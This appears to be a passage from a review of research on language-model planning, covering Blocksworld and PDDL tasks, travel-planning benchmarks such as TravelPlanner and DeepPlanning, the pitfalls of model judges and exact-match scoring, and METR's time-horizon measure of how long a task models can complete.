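Those zeros are hard to believe. GPT-4 solved a third of similar tasks when given one example in English, and the three models in the table, all from different companies, had identical scores on all twelve measures reported for this prompt. A fault in the prompt, or in the program that read the answers, would explain this better than a failure to plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results with PDDL look odd too, since it solved every task in the harder Blocksworld set but only 28% of those with three blocks. The researchers also had to exclude about a third of the 16,000 plans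 they expected, because the models returned nothing in time or the software couldn't read the answer.

The study also tested whether models copy plans from similar tasks. If a model has copied a plan but used the wrong blocks, consistently swapping the block names should make the plan valid. The researchers tried such swaps, and also moved actions from the start of the plan to the end. On tasks that need two actions, these repairs and some trimming raised the success rate by about 28% for models from 2025, but by only 11% for newer models. This suggests that newer models rely less on adapting a memorised plan, though faulty prompts could also cause failures that no swap can repair.

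With PDDL prompts, GPT 6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro made almost no errors on either set in the table. The tasks are therefore too easy to show whether later models plan better than Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they don't show how well models handle plans with hundreds of actions.

### How much of the progress comes from written reasoning

Every model that did well on the 360 competition tasks writes a long reasoning trace before answering. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1, which don't, solved 0 and 20 tasks. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's large improvement probably comes from its training for problems that require reasoning. But GPT-5 also differs from GPT-4.1 in other ways, and the study didn't test any model with its reasoning switched off, so its results can't separate the effect of the written steps from the effect of better training in general.

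The o1 results have the same limitation. OpenAI had not published the details of o1, but Valmeekam and colleagues guessed that it was built from a modified GPT-4o. If so, training it to reason helped raise the Blocksworld score from 213 to 587 tasks and the Mystery score from zero to 317.

Goebel and Zips compared two models with and without thinking. Without thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 54 of the 93 problems and Gemini 2 Flash solved 22. With thinking, they solved 59 and 33. These modest gains probably understate the effect of written reasoning, because the prompt told every model to explain its approach and give a reason for each action. The versions without thinking therefore also wrote a kind of CoT, so the comparison measures what trained reasoning adds to prompted reasoning.

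A chain-of-thought prompt did not consistently help the newest models. In Satellite, it raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 15% to 25% but lowered GPT 6 Sol's from 34% to 11%. Across all models, an average of 96% of the Satellite plans written with this prompt followed the rules, but only 17% reached the goal. The prompt's worked example tracks the state after each action, which may explain why it helped models avoid illegal actions more than it helped them choose useful ones. The examples that only tracked the blocks had the same weakness in 2024.

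Language models can produce some valid plans without writing out their reasoning. In 2024, Bohnet and colleagues fine-tuned a small Gemini model on finished plans alone, and it solved nearly all Blocksworld tasks with up to seven blocks. But it had trained on about 25,000 tasks from that one domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved far larger tasks in eight domains, with no examples from the tested domain in its prompt.

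## Travel planning and other benchmarks written in plain language

The competition tasks came with PDDL files, so VAL could check every action in a model's plan. People who ask a chatbot to plan a holiday don't supply such a file. The request, the rules and the plan are ordinary text, so researchers have to decide what counts as a valid plan. A low score can mean that the model planned badly, that it guessed an unwritten rule wrongly, or that the scoring program rejected a good plan.

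### TravelPlanner

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days. A request at the hardest level might be for a week in three cities for four people, with a budget of $5,000, Italian food, private rooms and no flights. An agent (a model that can call tools) searches databases of flights, distances, hotels, restaurants and attractions, then writes an itinerary.

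Every plan must also meet eight commonsense rules that the request doesn't mention. For example, travellers may not eat at the same restaurant twice, combine flights with driving their own car, or stay fewer nights than a hotel's minimum. GPT-4 Turbo converts the written itinerary into a fixed format, and a script checks it against the rules. A plan passes only if it breaks none of them. Graduate students wrote a valid plan for every request, so all the requests can be solved, unlike some of the River Crossing puzzles.

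These are the results for GPT-4 Turbo on the 1,000 test requests, when it had to search for the information and when the prompt supplied it:

| | Searched | Information supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense rules met, on average | 63.3% | 80.6% |
| Plans that met all commonsense rules | 2.0% | 15.2% |
| Plans that met all stated requirements | 5.5% | 23.1% |
| Plans that met everything | 0.6% | 4.4% |

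Plans met 80.6% of the rules overall, but a plan passes only if it meets all eight. If the rules were independent and equally hard, 0.806⁸ ≈ 18% of plans would pass, close to the measured 15.2%. The minimum-stay rule accounted for many of the failures. Even with all the information in the prompt, only 29% to 37% of plans met it, depending on the difficulty of the request. A simple program that picked the cheapest options met all the stated requirements in 31.8% of cases, more often than GPT-4 Turbo, but never produced a fully valid plan.

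These results are almost no evidence of whether chain-of-thought helps, because GPT-3.5 passed 0.4% of the test requests with it and 0.6% without it. Later systems have done far better. The system in *AutoRefine* (2026), which turns records of earlier runs into reusable skills, produced valid plans for 145 of 180 requests (80.6%), compared with 109 without those skills.

### Natural Plan

*NATURAL PLAN* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) puts all the necessary facts in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to search for them. It has 1,600 trips through three to ten European cities, 1,000 days of meetings with up to ten friends in San Francisco, and 1,000 work meetings to fit into people's calendars. A program extracts the dates, times and places from each answer and compares them with a single reference plan.

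The best scores in 2024 were 34.8% on trip planning, 47.0% on meeting planning and 48.9% on calendar scheduling. Every model solved less than 5% of the trips with ten cities. Zheng and colleagues examined ten of GPT-4o's errors on trips and found that seven plans used flights that didn't exist and three broke the date requirements. These are planning failures, but other low scores on this benchmark have different causes.

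### DeepPlanning

*DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) requires much more detailed itineraries, with times to the minute and a full account of the costs. A sample plan for two days in Nanjing has 28 timed entries, and the longest trips last seven days. A model converts the itinerary into a fixed format, and code checks 21 commonsense points and the traveller's own requirements. The benchmark also includes shopping tasks, in which the agent must fill a cart with suitable products and often find the best use of coupons. The cart must match the reference exactly.

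Zhang and colleagues ran several models on DeepPlanning with their reasoning switched on and off, which allows a comparison that the competition tasks did not. The table shows the share of tasks each model completed without an error in January 2026.

| Model | Travel, off | Travel, on | Shopping, off | Shopping, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.4% | 35.0% | 8.6% | 54.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.7% | 22.7% | 45.8% | 45.0% |
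| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.1% | 7.6% | 33.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.8% | 13.8% | 24.7% | 43.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.0% | 0.7% | 10.6% | 42.5% |

Reasoning helped every model on the travel tasks, and every model except Claude Opus 4.5 on the shopping tasks. This is good evidence that trained reasoning raises accuracy on tasks with many interacting requirements. But it's unclear how much of the gain comes from better planning and how much from better execution, since a written trace also helps a model add up costs and keep track of times.

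Zhang and colleagues examined 80 failed travel plans by Claude Opus 4.5. The most common errors were in combining the parts of the trip, such as scheduling two activities at once. An agent could also fail by not searching for the distance between two places, or by finding a price of 100 yuan and writing 150 in the plan.

### PlanBench-XL

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can find and combine the tools it needs from a large collection. The 327 tasks are questions about a shop's records, such as the status of a refund. There are 1,665 tools, and the agent sees only those it finds through a search function. One tool may turn a name into an order number, which another tool needs as its input. The shortest solutions take five to nine tool calls, and Liu and colleagues report that runs average about 25 turns, including searches. A program checks that the final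 answer matches the reference and came from a valid tool call.

Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 77.1% of the questions correctly and GPT-5.4 answered 51.9%. Some failures had little to do with planning. GPT-5.4 Mini scored 3.1%, and more than half of its tool calls were invalid, for instance because the arguments didn't match.

The stronger models more often started well and then went wrong. Across four models, 78% of the unhelpful calls in failed runs came after the agent had found a tool that would have brought it closer to the answer. GPT-5.4 ended 77% of its failed runs by saying that it couldn't determine the answer, although the prompt said that every task had a solution. As with the Tower of Hanoi, when a model gives up, we can't tell whether it could have found a plan. In a harder version of the test, insisting that agents continue after a wrong answer raised most models' accuracy by less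 than five percentage points, so stopping early was not the main problem there.

### Rules that the request doesn't state

One of Natural Plan's sample requests asks for a 14-day trip with five days in Helsinki, five in Barcelona and six in Florence. These stays add up to 16 days. The reference plan fits them in by counting each day with a flight as a day in both cities:

| Days | City | Days counted |
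|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Helsinki | 5 |
| 5–9 | Barcelona | 5 |
| 9–14 | Florence | 6 |

The request doesn't mention this convention. In the main experiment, models could infer it from five solved examples in the prompt. The published prompt for self-correction had no such examples, and all the models did worse after checking their answers. Zheng and colleagues suggest that strong models are overconfident about correcting themselves. Their own examples point to another cause, because the models' objections to the correct plan are reasonable if nobody has explained how to count the days. GPT-4 objected that the stays were too long for a 14-day trip, and shortened two of them. Gemini 1.5 Pro objected that the plan used day 5 twice.

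The same convention probably explains a strange result with newer models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), since updated with later models, reports that GPT-5.4 solved 5.3% of the trips and Gemini 3 Flash solved 98.4%. The two models scored about the same on the days of meetings (85.3% and 84.4%). In the trip answers, the researchers found that GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini counted a travel day only in the city of departure. A careful solver could work out the convention, because the stays don't fit otherwise, but the 93-point gap on trips is still weak evidence of how well the two models plan.

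La Malfa and colleagues also had models translate each task into PDDL for a classical planner. When the rules were complete, this raised GPT-5.4's score on Mystery Blocksworld from 33.3% to 100%. On Natural Plan's trip-planning tasks, however, its score fell from 5.3% to 3.3%. If the model miscounts the days in its translation, an exact search returns a plan with the same error. Translation did help the weaker GPT-5 mini plan days of meetings, raising its score from 24% to 53.3%.

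An easy remedy for an unstated rule is to put it in the prompt. The prompt in *GroupTravelBench* (2026) specifies that a trip of "3 days 2 nights" needs exactly three daily entries. Xie and colleagues deliberately left TravelPlanner's commonsense rules out of the prompt to test whether models would follow them without instructions. This is a legitimate test of everyday knowledge, but one of the rules forbids visiting the same restaurant twice, which many people would be happy to do. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that people may define common sense differently.

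### Requests with many good answers

Zheng and colleagues say that their tasks have enough requirements to leave only one solution, but another of their samples has several. Harold and Patrick need to meet for half an hour between 9:00 and 17:00. Harold is free all day. Patrick is free from 9:30 to 10:30 and for half an hour at 12:00, 13:30, 14:30 and 16:30. The request is only to find a time that works, and the meeting could start at six different times on the hour or half hour. The reference answer is 9:30, so exact matching marks the other five wrong.

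*Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (2026) found many itineraries that met every requirement but scored zero, for example because they visited the cities in a different order.

DeepPlanning avoids this in its shopping tasks by adjusting the prices and products until exactly one cart is best. For itineraries, a program can accept any plan that meets a list of rules, but someone must first turn vague expectations into exact limits. For example, *VeriTrip* (2026) limits local transport to 35% of a full day's activity time, so a plan with 36% fails, although few travellers would notice the difference.

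### Language models as judges

Some researchers have another language model grade the plans, because it can accept unexpected answers and judge requirements that are hard to write as code. But it may approve an invalid plan that sounds sensible, as GPT-4 did with many of its own Blocksworld plans.

Researchers often defend a model used as a judge by reporting how often it agrees with people. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), the researchers agreed with a model's final verdict on an agent's work in 43 of 50 cases. But agreement can be high even when a judge misses every error. If 90 of 100 plans are valid, a judge that approves everything agrees with a perfect checker 90% of the time. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) found nearly this pattern in a grammar test, where a panel of models agreed with human judges on 94.9% of the items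 but caught only 11% of the doubtful ones. Judges of plans should likewise be tested on enough invalid plans to measure how many they miss.

Judges can also be inconsistent. When La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5 mini mark the same answers three times, the measured success rate for GPT-5.4's meeting plans varied by 12 percentage points.

Benchmarks that check rules with code can also have this uncertainty. *TREK* (2026) points out that TravelPlanner's score depends on the model that extracts the plan from the text. If that model extracts the wrong date, the script checks a plan that differs from the one the agent wrote.

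### Illegal steps behind a good final score

*Roles with Rails* (2026) describes two ways to score a plan on Natural Plan. Suppose a visitor plans to meet three friends. The first and third meetings are each valid on their own, but the second starts before the visitor can get there. The permissive method counts every valid meeting and gives two out of three. The strict method stops at the first error and gives one. VAL would reject the whole plan, because an action that cannot be applied leaves no defined state to continue from.

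In an itinerary, such errors are easy to overlook. DeepPlanning's sample trip to Nanjing has the travellers exploring the Laomendong area until 17:00 and starting dinner at a teahouse at the same time, with no entry for getting there. The teahouse may be next door, but nothing in the text shows that it is, and the plan lists even a 40-metre walk to lunch. A checker that tested only opening hours and the total cost would miss the error.

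### Early mistakes that nothing corrects

Bohnet and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that a model given a task only as text must produce the whole plan without confirming that any step is correct. For the 14-day trip, for example, GPT-4o planned to go from Barcelona to Helsinki, take a direct flight to Florence that didn't exist, and then spend six days in Florence. A booking website would not have offered that flight, and the model could then have changed the order of the cities.

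Feedback helps only if the agent interprets it correctly. TravelPlanner's flight data is from 2022, and some agents searched for dates in the wrong year. They got empty results, repeated the same search and eventually stopped without correcting the date.

Liu and colleagues tested how much the form of the feedback matters by replacing tools that the agent needed. Some replacements returned an error message, while others returned a plausible but wrong value. Agents could still solve each task another way. They never used an error message as input for a later call, but they used 42% of the wrong values. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 51.9% to about 30% when only one route to the answer remained, and to 11.4% when that route was the longest one. Gemini 3.1 Pro was not among the four models in this analysis, so the effect on the strongest model is unknown.

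Researchers can also give agents clearer feedback. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) turns TravelPlanner into an environment that shows the remaining budget after every choice. For example, after choosing a $474 flight on a $1,700 budget, the agent sees that it has $1,226 left. The agent no longer has to track its spending, so the task tests less of its execution.

### Long tasks, long context and long-term memory

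*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of more than 1,500 papers, separates three properties that researchers often confuse. A long-horizon task needs many actions or decisions in sequence. A long context is a large amount of text that a model can read at once. Long-term memory keeps information available at later steps or in later sessions. A test can involve any one of these without the others.

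Natural Plan is an example of a short task with a long context. Zheng and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro up to 800 solved trips in one prompt, about 355,000 tokens. Accuracy rose from 2.7% with one example to 39.9% with 800, but no trip had more than ten cities. The million-move Tower of Hanoi, by contrast, was a very long task in which every call had a short prompt.

*FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) combines a long task with long-term memory. An agent manages a simulated football club for 20 years and makes decisions at about 340 to 400 points, starting a new conversation each time. The software supplies the current situation and lets the agent look up past facts, but the agent's plans and reasons carry over only if it writes them in a notebook. All 15 models completed the 20 years, and Claude Fable 5 had the highest average score. Some models kept adding to their notebooks without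 removing anything, while others rewrote their plans every season. A low score can therefore come from poor notes as well as poor planning.

A long task doesn't necessarily require foresight either. Finding a meeting time over five working days takes more reading than over one, but the model still only has to check each time against the calendars. Rejecting Monday at 10:00 doesn't change which times are available on Tuesday. La Malfa and colleagues argue that Natural Plan's tasks are closer to constraint satisfaction (finding values that meet a set of conditions) than to planning a sequence of actions. FM-Bench does require foresight, because building up young players benefits the club only years later. Models that reduced such investments near the end of the 20 years tended to score higher. This is only a correlation across 15 models, but counting decisions alone would not have revealed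 it.

### The software around the model

An agent's score depends on both the model and its harness, the software that calls tools, stores information and controls when the model is called again. In *OneDayAgent*, Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a harness on AgentIF-OneDay, a benchmark that scores agents from 0 to 1 on 104 everyday tasks, such as researching a topic and preparing a presentation. They used GLM-5.2 throughout and switched two harness features on and off. One divided the task into smaller parts, and the other checked the finished work and repaired errors.

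| Features switched on | Score | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.771 | 27.6 |
| Division into parts | 0.804 | 38.1 |
| Final check and repair | 0.804 | 29.7 |
| Both | 0.821 | 53.6 |

The full version gained five points but took almost twice as long, and it did worse than the simplest version on 12 tasks. Changing the model had a larger effect, with five models scoring between 0.613 and 0.821 on the same harness. Switching the judge from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro lowered the score of one unchanged set of answers by 3.1 points, about as much as either feature had added.

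The harness can also do part of the planning. In *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026), software tracks the running cost of a TravelPlanner trip, using the same arithmetic as the official scorer, and removes options that would break a requirement. This is a sensible way to get a valid itinerary, but it doesn't show that the model can stay within a budget by itself, so the score isn't comparable with GPT-4's 0.6% in 2024.

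### What the remedies give up

Partial credit distinguishes a nearly complete solution from no progress. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, gave agents up to three hours for each of 77 computer tasks. In 30 of them, the agent had to write a program that reproduced another program's behaviour from examples. Across 15 models, the average score on these tasks was 0.221 with pass-or-fail marking and 0.653 with credit for intermediate stages. GPT-6 Astra did best over all 77 tasks, averaging 0.69 and solving or almost solving 37.

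Partial credit can make a finished plan look more useful than it is. On DeepPlanning's travel tasks, GPT-5.2 earned 85.8% of the available credit but produced an error-free itinerary only 35.0% of the time. Developers can use the higher figure to track progress, but a traveller gets little benefit from correct hotel bookings if the itinerary depends on a connection that doesn't exist.

Generated tasks make it harder for a model to succeed by remembering an answer. Researchers can't disguise the words in a travel-planning task as they did in Blocksworld, because the commonsense rules depend on the meanings of words such as "hotel". Liu and colleagues instead filled their shop's records with invented values that a model could not guess, and used a program to confirm that each task had a solution. However, their questions don't come from real customers. Zhang and colleagues used real data on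 hotels and trains, but a program combined the requirements, and they warn that actual requests may differ.

A hidden formal model, like the PDDL files behind the plain-language tasks of Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, lets researchers check every step exactly without using a language model as a judge. This works only if the English text contains all the rules in the file, and someone has to write those rules beforehand. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025) tries to include situations that such tests usually leave out. In some of its travel tasks, the user's preferences emerge only over several turns, and in others the agent has to recognise that its tools can't fulfil the request.

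## How long a task models complete with and without written reasoning

METR checks only finished work, so it doesn't have to define a good plan, as tests that score itineraries do. It gives agents software tasks that a program can score, and rates each task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. By this measure, the best models went from completing two-second tasks in 2019 to completing tasks of about a work week in late 2026. Better training, better tools and longer reasoning traces all contributed to this progress, so measuring the effect of written reasoning requires a separate comparison.

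### Timing people and fitting a curve

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure with 170 tasks. These are some of their examples:

| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
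| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a tool for testing stock trades run 30 times faster |

The researchers recorded more than 800 attempts by professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For 21 tasks they had no timings and used their own estimates. Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its successes:

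*p* = σ(*β* × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the human time for the task, and σ is the same S-shaped function that Huang and colleagues used for their ability scores. Each model has its own fitted values of *h* and *β*. When *t* equals *h*, the predicted success rate is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The parameter *β* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

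Suppose a model has *h* = 2 hours and *β* = 0.6, with logarithms to base 2, so that every doubling of the human time lowers the number inside σ by 0.6:

| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

The curve crosses 80% at about 24 minutes, so this model's 80% time horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

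That ratio is too large for a model that makes uncorrected errors at a constant rate. If every minute of human work carried the same risk of failure, the 80% horizon would be only ln(0.5) / ln(0.8) ≈ 3.1 times shorter than the 50% horizon. Real curves are probably flatter because tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon is 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore reflects the share of such tasks a model can do more than its chance of success on any one of them.

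### From two seconds to a work week

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the best models doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. OpenAI's o3 was already above this trend, and progress has since been faster. These are some of the estimates, which come from successive versions of the task set:

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
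|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | – |
| o3 | 110 minutes | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | about a work week | – |

The intervals became so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the set had few very long tasks and that the human completion times for many of those were guesses. Small decisions in the analysis also began to affect the results more. METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In May it warned that the task set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

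The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a report by The Information that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow tenfold per year, compared with a little over threefold under the 2025 trend. In January, Cotra had expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours.

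The rate at which time horizons grow is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But counting the attempts in which people had failed raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%, because the successful times alone evidently understate how hard those tasks are. METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which could change the trend, but this has not been tested.

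### Equal ratios that are not equal gains

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether the time humans take on a task predicts its difficulty for models equally well at all task lengths. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for models by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of 228 tasks from the results of 26 models without assuming this constant increase. They found that difficulty rises steadily with human time over most of the range but hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes.

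A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than METR's, largely because its predictions were better for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

In 83% of the sets of repeated attempts by the same model on the same task, the attempts all succeeded or all failed. That share would have been about 60% if success depended only on how long the task takes a human, so something other than length makes a particular task easy or hard for a particular model.

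### Taking the written reasoning away

METR's agents can write out their reasoning, run programs and read the results until they reach a limit on tokens or time. The rise in task length from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 110 minutes for o3 can't be attributed to written reasoning alone, because o3 also had newer training and used tools better. To isolate the effect of written reasoning, an experimenter needs to give the same model the same timed problems twice, once with written reasoning and once with an immediate answer.

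Mathematics problems suit this comparison because the answer can be a single number. The experimenter turns off the reasoning mode and has the model begin its reply with the answer, without any working. Fitting METR's curve to the results gives a time horizon without CoT. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model solves half of the three-minute problems without reasoning and half of the three-hour problems with it. Reasoning makes its time horizon 60 times longer, which is about six doublings. At the 2025 rate of progress, removing the reasoning would be equivalent to going back more than three years.

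A model can do extra computation before answering even if it writes no reasoning. Filler such as Wei and colleagues' row of dots did not help models released before 2024, but it helps many recent ones. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, solves substantially more mathematics problems when unrelated filler tokens come between the question and its answer, although it still can't write any working. The gap between a bare immediate answer and a full reasoning trace therefore combines the benefit of more computation with the benefit of using written intermediate results. Comparing the trace with filler of the same length would come closer to measuring the benefit of the written results.

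If the bend that Nguyen and Fithian found also exists in mathematics, a model that completes 3-minute tasks without written reasoning and 30-minute tasks with it could be only slightly more capable when it reasons. An increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours would be much stronger evidence that written reasoning helps, even though the ratio is the same.

With written reasoning, the best models have time horizons of several hours on mathematics. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to 50 problems from a website of mathematical programming puzzles and found 50% horizons of 4.3 hours for GPT-5.4, 3.4 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.6 hours for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Only three or four problems were longer than these horizons, so the exact order of the models means little. The difference between these figures and an immediate-answer horizon on school competition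 problems would not measure the effect of reasoning alone, because the problems also differ.

A test of immediate answers also can't include long plans, because a model writing a long plan can use the actions it has already written, even without reasoning, as the maze solvers did with their paths. DeepPlanning compares models with reasoning on and off, which gives more direct evidence for tasks with many interacting requirements.

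### Hours of work and dependent decisions

A model with a long time horizon does not necessarily plan far ahead. *The "Length" of "Horizons"* argues that the time a task takes is generally a poor description of its difficulty, and *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* points out that this time reflects both the number of subtasks and how hard each one is. In an extreme case, a person solving the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks at one move per second would need 12 days without a break, but would have nothing to decide after learning the rule.

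METR excludes the simplest form of this problem by counting a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could share the work. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Such a task contains dependent decisions, but the time a person takes to complete it doesn't show how many there are or how early a mistake would have to be noticed.

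Debugging also provides constant feedback. An agent can run the program, read the error message and try something else, and it can usually undo a bad change. A software agent could therefore reach a long horizon by correcting itself often, without planning far ahead, much as GPT-4 did better in Blocksworld when it received error feedback from VAL.

Kwa and colleagues' analysis of failed attempts gives this explanation some support. They compared a GPT-4 model from late 2023 with the reasoning model o1:

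| Reason for failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong calculation or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Gave up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Repeated actions that had failed | 12 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

o1's largest improvement was that it rarely repeated a failed action. Poor planning was no less common among its failures, but this comparison is limited because the samples are small and o1 succeeded on more tasks, so its failures came from harder ones. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability, better recovery from mistakes, better logical reasoning and better use of tools. They also found that agents struggled when an environment gave no clear feedback or when they had to look for relevant information unprompted.

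The longer tasks were rated for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones, but their scores rose about as fast over time on the messier half as on the tidier half.

### METR's caveats and a test against real work

METR (2026) describes the time horizon as the amount of human labour that an agent can replace in half of its attempts. It is commonly misread as how long the agent can work on its own, but the agent is usually much faster than a human. A horizon also applies only to the kind of task that METR measured. Horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models misread the screen.

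A task's length also depends on who does it. In METR's own software projects, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. METR therefore compares a two-hour horizon with two hours of work by a new employee rather than by someone who knows the project.

METR's November 2026 update included tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks offer much less scope for trial and error, because an agent can't get immediate feedback on a research idea as it can by running code. They also require knowledge and taste, so a poor score doesn't show that planning is the missing ability.

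*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's measure with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal use of AI. At 80% success, the horizons expected from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as those Google found. Naam concludes that the well-known charts badly overstate what models can do in practice.

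The size of this gap is uncertain. Naam derived the longer horizons from a general index of benchmark scores, and METR didn't measure them directly. Naam also discusses the objection that company work may include requests nobody could complete. METR's own results give reason to expect some gap, since its tasks come with complete instructions and an automatic test of success. Employees often have to work out what the task is before they can plan how to do it.
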